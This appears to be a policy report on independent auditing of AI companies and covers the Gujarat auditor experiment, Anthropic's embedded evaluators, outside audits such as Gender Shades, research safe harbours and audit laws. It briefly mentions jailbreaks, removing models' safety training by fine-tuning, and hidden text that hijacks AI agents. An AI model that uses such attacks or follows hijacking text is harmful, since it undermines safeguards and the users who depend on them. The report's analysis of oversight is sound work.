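Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, so researchers have had few chances to study what happens when they don't. The best test comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), for which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change the audit rules for some factories and not others.

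In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false figures.

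But auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

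1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
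4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual air and water pollution under both systems.

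| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the rechecks placed there | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but 59 per cent of rechecks found levels above it. Auditors most often reported a figure slightly below the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the second and third rows show that some continued.

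The factories also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution at the factories about six months after the last audit visit, it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically spread). The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

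Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found an improvement. The same firms told the truth more often when they no longer gained from lying, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business even with rechecks. And a randomly assigned auditor would still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

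### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from textile factories in ways that matter.

A recheck would catch an invented test result much more reliably than it would catch a lenient judgement. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument at the same outlet, and a second evaluator could likewise rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, given the same version of the model and enough computing power. But no instrument can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", and two honest evaluators may disagree about it.

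The motive is different too. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell the cheapest clean report, and many apparently made up numbers to do it. Nothing in the public record suggests that METR or any other evaluator of frontier models has done that. An evaluator that takes no fee is under pressure mainly because it needs the company to grant it access again for the next project. This is likely to cause milder problems that are harder to detect, such as a question the evaluator did not press or a criticism it dropped. METR has admitted to small compromises of this kind, and rereading its test results would not reveal them.

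The Gujarat audits were also compulsory. A factory that refused one risked closure, whereas an AI company can turn away an assigned auditor it dislikes unless the law forbids it. The researchers had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year, but very few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer in depth, so there would be few auditors to assign at random.

The trial is strong evidence that a company's power to choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the findings, even when auditors are certified and nominally face penalties. It does not show how large the effect is in AI. But it undermines the common defence that a particular auditor is too professional to be influenced, because the firms in Gujarat behaved differently depending on the terms they worked under.

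### Accenture inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement that resembles Gujarat's old system in that the company chose the evaluator and will pay it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators from Accenture, led by its specialist AI business Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models pursue their intended aims, and test safeguards. They are to work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models develop in training, follow release decisions and talk to staff.

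The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most demanding grades of audit would cost several million dollars a year per developer, so the money could in principle support a whole profession of auditors rather than a single team. But because so much of it would come from one of the companies to be examined, its source matters more than that of a small contract.

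Anthropic acknowledged this problem, saying there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the money should come from a pool or from government, and that it would pay directly because neither arrangement existed yet. This is a fair reason to start with direct payment, but it would be a worse reason to continue it in five years, when a firm that had built a large business on Anthropic's fees might not want the system to change.

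Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic beyond the audit fee. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients buy Claude, which gives it a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. As a customer, it would normally count as a second party. That label doesn't fit exactly, because Accenture is not testing Claude to decide whether to buy it, but it is only loosely a third party.

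Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that installs AI in many industries knows how companies use it. Such a firm may well think of failures that a research group would miss, for example when a bank connects a model to old software that nobody fully understands. But Anthropic could get the same knowledge by hiring Accenture as an adviser and leaving the conclusions about safety to someone else.

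Research on credit ratings suggests that auditors may be less independent when more business is at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. No such rule covers AI evaluators, but Accenture could adopt a version of it by keeping the evaluators and their managers out of the Claude business and making sure that nobody's bonus depends on both the evaluations and that business.

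Four weeks later, Anthropic said an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy as large as Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the joint business group could not. Whether Accenture meets Anthropic's standard depends on whether "evaluator" means the whole firm or the people whose careers are tied to Claude.

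### The case against METR

METR has none of these commercial ties, but it has attracted harsher criticism. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators "such as METR", and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no and gives four reasons.

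SE Gyges considers personal ties the most serious concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. SE Gyges thinks that by this standard METR might have to decline to assess Anthropic altogether, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

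METR says that the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments of companies are its "highest priority", and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company still can't tell how those friendships affected the assessment. METR's record is a better answer. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once, which evaluators who merely wanted to please their friends probably wouldn't have done. They might still have been harsher on a company where they had no friends, and an outside review of the kind SE Gyges proposes would be a cheap way to learn more.

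The second objection is that auditors have too few people. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. An audit does not need to examine everything, and a small METR team was enough to produce a useful estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. But Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators report incidents, assess how models are trained and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The objection seems right for that continuous work.

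Anthropic can reply that it is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. More partners can provide more auditors, but Accenture, the partner best able to supply hundreds of people, also has the closest business ties to Anthropic.

METR is funded by donations and refuses cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. SE Gyges points out that this access is the companies' main product and that METR's share of it is worth millions of dollars. These credits differ from a fee because METR could not spend them on salaries, but they still create a dependence. If a company withdrew them, an evaluator that uses AI to read thousands of documents would have to do less work or find a large sum of money.

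SE Gyges also traces METR's donations back towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds much of the non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The foundation, under an earlier name, funded the research centre that METR split off from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme's money came from Coefficient Giving. SE Gyges suspects that the foundation always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. Even without that suspicion, the connections are close enough that METR's readers should know about them. They are much weaker evidence of influence than a direct payment would be, because METR's reviewers would have to expect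 that news of an unfavourable finding would pass back through two institutions and lose METR a grant.

Lastly, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and can end its access. A bank cannot send a government supervisor away, and the supervisor's employer can punish the bank. The replies mostly concede this point. Some years earlier, METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Neither statement supports the comparison with bank supervisors, which was the weakest part of Amodei's proposal. SE Gyges calls the comparison a lie intended to sabotage regulation, but offers no evidence of intent beyond the comparison's weakness.

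Much of the criticism is weaker if METR's role is to report what it sees at Anthropic rather than to regulate the company. An auditor with friends at a company and no power over it can still report something true that nobody else was in a position to see. The public should then treat METR's reports as useful evidence, without assuming that anyone is supervising Anthropic.

### Disclosing ties

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to publish their funding, in-kind gifts, business with the company and close personal relationships. Disclosure doesn't make evaluators any less dependent, but it lets readers give a finding less weight and lets critics scrutinize evaluators, as SE Gyges did with METR's own statement. The drawbacks are that staff lose some privacy and readers may dismiss sound work because of a harmless friendship.

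Recusal is a stricter measure, and Apollo Research uses it to keep anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A similar rule for close friends and former partners would address the social ties more directly, but in a field this small it might exclude some of the few people who understand the systems. Evaluators could apply the rule only to whoever leads an assessment or signs its conclusions, and disclose the ties of other staff.

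### Changing who pays

If a central fund commissioned and paid for the audits, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly, so they couldn't use fees to reward a lenient auditor or punish a harsh one. Each frontier developer might pay into the fund according to how much it spends on training models.

A voluntary fund with only a few contributors would still be vulnerable to pressure. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the money, one that disliked a report could threaten to withdraw its share. A compulsory levy, or a commitment to pay for several years regardless of what the auditors find, would prevent that. Government funding would end the companies' leverage over the budget, but the auditors would then depend on yearly spending decisions by politicians, who may be eager for the local AI industry to succeed.

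The Gujarat trial does not show how to pay for such a system permanently, because the researchers raised the money for its central fund themselves. This remedy also leaves companies in control of what auditors can see. Donors already pay METR's staff, so it has much of what a pool would provide, but it still worries about staying on good terms with the companies for that reason.

Paying auditors in advance is a more limited way to protect their independence. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings, and OpenAI says that its payments to testers never depend on the results. Under such terms, an auditor's fee for the current report doesn't depend on its findings, but the auditor could still soften them in the hope of winning another contract.

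### Changing who chooses

If an outside body assigned the auditor, a company could no longer choose one it expected to be lenient. The body would need a list of competent firms, which accreditation would help it compile. An accredited firm would also risk losing its accreditation if it filed a misleading report.

Accreditation is weak protection by itself. Every auditor in the Gujarat trial was certified, but 29 per cent of readings under the old system were false reports of compliance. Accreditation also costs money, which large consultancies can afford more easily than university teams, and AI has few agreed standards for examining auditors. Forced rotation did not fix the old system in Gujarat either, because a factory that had to replace its auditor after three years could choose another lenient one.

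The organisations with the most relevant experience for writing those standards would also profit from them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. It warns that the practice may achieve little if evaluators get too little access, too few resources or no influence on decisions. These points are sensible, but Apollo sells its expertise in this area and would gain from better-funded evaluations. A body that adopted such a design should also let evaluators investigate subjects the developer has made no claims about.

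Assigning auditors to AI companies has its own drawbacks. METR learned over several reviews which assumptions to question in Anthropic's reports, and a newly assigned team would need months to catch up. Companies would also object, with some reason, to giving people they had not vetted access to their most valuable secrets. The assigning body could let a company reject a candidate over a security risk or conflict of interest, as long as the company gave its reason in writing and could not keep rejecting candidates indefinitely.

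### Checking the auditors

The rechecks in Gujarat gave auditors reason to expect that someone would notice a false reading. American accountants have faced a comparable check since 2002, when Congress created a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. In AI audits, a second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's work, with the same access.

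Rechecking 20 per cent of audits would deter AI evaluators less than it deterred Gujarat's auditors, because AI evaluators do far fewer audits. If a dishonest auditor files false readings at ten factories, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one is rechecked is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For an evaluator who publishes two big assessments a year, the chance would be only 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). For frontier developers, the team doing the rechecks would have to look at every important assessment, though it could limit itself to a sample of the evidence in each.

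Such checks work best when another team can repeat the first team's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued in response to METR's move into Anthropic's offices that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but the Gujarat results support Solaiman's point about repeatability. When nobody can repeat a judgement, a second team could at least read the evidence behind the redactions and say whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

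Adding audit teams has considerable drawbacks. Each extra team exposes the company's secrets to more people, takes up more staff time with questions, and adds work for a small pool of experts who may also know one another. The company would also have to agree to the extra teams, unless the law required them.

### Fixing the terms of access

Unlike these changes, a fixed term would stop a company from cutting off an unwelcome auditor. The contract could guarantee access for, say, two years and let the company end it early only for listed reasons, such as a leak or a serious security breach. A neutral arbitrator could settle disputes about whether a listed reason applied. If the company did end access early, the auditor could announce it and publish what it had already found.

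The contract should also settle editing rights for the whole period, because an evaluator who expects to negotiate better terms later has a reason to be agreeable now. In autumn 2026, METR was working under two sets of terms at once, because Jurkovic and colleagues still faced a veto that their colleagues inside the company did not.

A company would give up some protection by signing. It might be stuck with an auditor who was slow or not very good, and it would have to keep supplying equipment and answering questions through its busiest releases. A trial period of a few months, ending before the auditor had reported anything, would let the company end the worst mismatches.

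As the term neared its end, an auditor who wanted a renewal would again have a reason to please the company. A single long term with no renewal would avoid this, but the auditor would have to leave just when it knew the company best. Unlike a compulsory levy or an assigning body, a fixed term needs no new institution, so Anthropic or OpenAI could offer one in its next audit contract.

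## What can auditors learn when the company does not consent?

If a company refuses access, an auditor can still test any of its products that the public can use. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that government economists developed this kind of study to detect racial discrimination in housing. The economists did not need the landlords' permission. Typically, two testers, one Black and one white, would tell the same landlord the same story about their income and family. If landlords regularly offered a viewing only to the white tester, race was the most likely reason.

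### The main methods

Paired inputs apply the same idea to software. An auditor might submit each of 100 CVs to a hiring program twice, changing only the applicant's name from Claire to Fatima. If the name made no difference, Claire would score higher in about half of the pairs. She would score higher in 65 or more pairs by chance in fewer than one in 500 such tests, so that result would be good evidence that the name matters. It would not show how much real applicants lose, because real CVs also differ in schools, employers and addresses.

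Some systems respond to a person's history, so auditors create simulated users, such as an account that watches only dieting videos, and record what the service recommends next. The auditors control the history exactly, but the accounts may not behave much like real people.

Real users can donate records of what a service showed them, often through screenshots or a browser add-on. These records are probably the best outside evidence of what people experience, provided the volunteers resemble other users. Auditors can also scrape, which means using a program to copy large numbers of public pages. Scraping can show how common something is in public, but it misses what happens in private, including most conversations with chatbots.

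Auditors can also buy access as a business customer would and send their tests directly to the model. Sometimes this access also lets them modify the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who removed models' safety training by fine-tuning them through the companies' own services.

### Gender Shades

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, needed only ordinary customer access to test software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of members of parliament, with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. In May 2017 they ran the pictures through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

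Researchers repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. For each product, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions within seven months. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public naming pushed the three to improve, but does not prove it, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. The three companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of picture. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the study contained enough detail for a company to build a similar set.

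IBM tested its new version on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99 per cent confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Both figures may be accurate, but a company that could choose how its auditor measured errors would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

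### Instacart and Grok

In 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaigning organisations, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, investigated whether the grocery delivery service Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same goods. Instacart had bought Eversight, an AI company that runs price tests, in 2022. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments with 437 volunteers in September 2025. The volunteers chose the same products from the same store and sent in screenshots. They did this at the same time, so any price differences could not be due to the store changing its prices between one shopper and the next.

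Nearly three-quarters of the items appeared at two to five different prices, and basket totals varied by an average of 7 per cent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*. The screenshots could not show how widely Instacart used the tests. Instacart itself confirmed that it ran them with roughly ten retailers, according to TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, then opened an investigation. On 22 December, Instacart said it would end the tests, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

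Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posts many of its images publicly, so outsiders can collect them. AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 user requests for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that most of those people appeared to be women.

Estimates of the full scale varied. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated, with deliberate caution, that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 65 per cent, but its figure included images of men and children and came from a statistical model. Readers could be sure that the problem was enormous, but not whether it involved closer to two million images or three million.

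AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the share on X had fallen below 10 per cent by mid-January, and takes this as a sign that X had added safeguards. But anyone who scraped only X would have missed that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

### What the company cannot control

The companies had no say in what these auditors examined. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave out combinations of race and gender, but the main finding of Gender Shades was about such a combination. According to Raji and colleagues, the American standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition but did not measure differences between demographic groups until after Gender Shades.

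A company also cannot prepare for a test it does not expect. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, though announced visits could be better for finding organisational problems. Similarly, surprise tests may well be better for learning how an AI product treats people, and arranged visits for learning how the company makes decisions. But the surprise is lost if the company recognises the auditor, as Meta did when it tracked Japanese regulators' searches.

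Outside auditors can give a company a chance to respond without letting it edit the report. The Gender Shades team sent its paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and the results appeared in the press with the names included on 9 February 2018. The team modelled this process on the way security researchers report software flaws. When Buolamwini presented the study later that month, she included IBM's updated results.

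### What outsiders cannot see

Outside audits usually take place after release and with little access to data or models, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. They therefore miss a company's training data, its managers' decisions, and models it uses only internally.

A chatbot's refusal may come from the model, a filter or the app, and Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider cannot easily tell which. This matters because a business customer who connects to the model directly may not get the same filter. The company can also change the model without notice, so a second test may give a different result without the auditor ever learning why.

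Outsiders have the same trouble explaining an improvement. IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied training data had helped fix their gender classifiers. The follow-up confirmed that the classifiers had improved, but could not show whether new data, a new training method or something else was the cause.

### Closed accounts and legal threats

A company can end most outside tests of its models by closing the auditor's account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees,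 and Midjourney makes it hard to open a new account by banning users' credit cards and email addresses.

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that fear of suspension led some of them to study milder problems, or to share findings only with people they knew. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone who was deterred from doing it at all.

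Auditors who test a system without the company's consent also risk being sued. Companies' terms of service forbid many of the tests that safety researchers want to run, such as trying to make a model produce hate speech. Companies can also sue under American hacking and copyright laws, though how these apply to someone who tricks a chatbot is complicated. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

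Social media researchers had faced such threats earlier. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook told researchers at New York University to stop studying its ad delivery, and how Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Companies sometimes have good reason to object to crowdsourced studies on privacy grounds, because a volunteer's screen may show other people's posts, but they can also use privacy as an excuse to stop a study they don't want.

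### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises to researchers acting in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these researchers and would waive any terms of service that forbade their tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, would give reasons for any suspension, and would restore accounts it had closed wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's data, and keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

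Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on what someone had done, judged afterwards, so a person who misused a model would not qualify. For account access, universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers and take responsibility for their conduct. This seems workable, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still accept only a few friendly institutions. Their most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith.

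No company can promise protection from criminal law. Asking an image generator for certain pictures can be a crime even when the purpose is to test it, which matters for systems like Grok. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

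*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to 2025 work by Longpre and others on reporting flaws, compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Someone who discovered a trick that worked on several companies' models had to tell each company separately, so the team built a form, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that can send one report to several organisations. The form makes reporting easier but does not by itself protect anyone's account.

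### What companies have adopted

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. By July 2024 it promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed its rules. In March 2026 it also began paying for reports of some safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This scheme generally excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some of them.

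In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and exempts them from terms that would restrict their research. The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. It has no specific provision for restoring suspended accounts, and HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had adopted it.

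Anthropic uses HackerOne, but its policy of 7 May 2026 has its own wording. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules and says it will generally presume that they are acting in good faith. But it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are, which the 2024 proposal objected to. The programme covers faults in Anthropic's code and infrastructure, and people who find jailbreaks or harmful answers have to report them to a separate email address. A researcher who tests Claude's behaviour without an invitation therefore has less protection under this policy than one who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's website.

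### Do the two kinds of audit help each other?

In theory, outside findings push companies to let auditors in, and the auditors can then explain what the outsiders found. Facebook's case supports this. Raji and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union, acting for housing groups, a trade union and job seekers, won access to Facebook's advertising system in a legal settlement to analyse it for discrimination. Repeated audits later showed that job and housing advertisements still discriminated after Facebook had said it would stop. Inside access and outside checks both played a part, though Facebook agreed to give access in a legal dispute, not simply because a report had embarrassed it.

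The Hugging Face investigation supports the second half of the theory. The victim's records showed what the attackers had done, but the outside investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn why.

There is more reason to doubt that embarrassment alone leads to consent. The companies in Gender Shades and the Instacart study could answer their critics by changing their products, without opening their records. X seems to have restricted Grok's images mainly where the public could see them. A company can even use an outside method in its advertising. According to Raji and colleagues, the facial recognition firm Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address complaints about how the company had obtained people's photographs.

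Invited testing may also weaken outside work. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Researchers who hope to get in may soften their criticism, and a company can cite the few testers it has chosen when it refuses others.

Outsiders may not learn much even when a company agrees to help. Social scientists who worked directly with Facebook received incomplete data after long delays. The data came without a clear guide to what the entries meant, and the scientists could not make sense of it.

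## Which laws and public commitments oblige companies to cooperate?

A company that agrees to cooperate can still hand over incomplete data, as Facebook did with the social scientists, so legislators have begun to require some cooperation by law.

Of the regimes in the table, only New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's Digital Services Act required companies to undergo outside audits in December 2026, and legislators did not write either law with frontier AI in mind. Illinois has passed an audit law for frontier AI developers, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but its audits do not start until 2028. Otherwise, cooperation depends on what companies choose to sign.

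| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Access owed | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | In force; yearly audit | None specified | The employer or the tool's vendor | Summary of results | $500 for a first violation, then $1,500 each |
| Digital Services Act, EU | In force; yearly audit | Relevant data, premises, answers to questions | The platform | Report without confidential information | 6% of worldwide turnover |
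| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, EU | In use; signing is optional | Appropriate access for outside evaluators | The developer | Summaries, where needed | None under the code itself |
| Illinois act | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million each |
| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | As agreed | The government | As agreed | None |
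| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No terms announced | The developer | No terms announced | None |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers and employment agencies to have their automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias. It places no such duty on the vendors that build the tools, although many employers rely on an audit that the vendor bought. If the vendor refuses to help, the employer has to stop using the tool or break the law, but the auditor cannot legally force the vendor to cooperate. The auditor cannot be anyone who helped build the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

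The city's rules require auditors to calculate impact ratios for combinations of sex and race, which the Northeastern team had agreed to leave out of the pymetrics audit. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

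In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved in the decision.

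Each fine is small, but the fines can add up because each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $547,000 (one violation at $500 and 364 at $1,500), which would worry most employers if they expected to be checked.

### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit. The audit checks whether they meet their duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks that their recommendation systems create. The companies must give auditors the relevant data, let them onto the premises, answer their questions, and not hamper or unduly influence their work.

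The independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous year, must promise not to sell any in the following year, and must step down after ten years. The fee cannot depend on the result. However, a platform still chooses its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one, and must explain any part it could not examine. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations or justify doing nothing. The platform publishes the audit report within three months of receiving it, leaving out confidential information, and sends the complete version to regulators.

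Most of the first reports came out in late 2024. Some auditors declined to judge duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The companies did not impose these gaps, and auditors have good reason not to pre-empt a regulator. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so these reports lacked opinions on the duties where readers most needed them.

The act covers AI only as part of a designated service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform. Outside researchers had been counting the sexualised images Grok produced. A company that sells the same kind of model to businesses but has no large platform does not have to undergo an audit under the act.

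### Researchers the company did not choose

Article 40 of the same act gives outsiders a route to internal data that does not depend on the company's goodwill. It is not an audit in the strict sense, because the researchers study risks to the public and need not reach a conclusion about compliance. The main procedure has been open since 29 October 2025:

1. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe.
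2. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
4. The regulator decides, and the researchers eventually publish their results free of charge.

The regulator therefore decides which researchers get access, so the company cannot use access to reward friendly ones. The company can still object that access would expose trade secrets, but an official can overrule the objection.

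Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data, such as public posts. X's terms of service forbade researchers from scraping this data, and the Commission found that X's own process for granting access created unnecessary barriers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, misleading verification badges and a deficient library of advertisements. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so a two-year research project that needed the data could have ended before the fine was issued.

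### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

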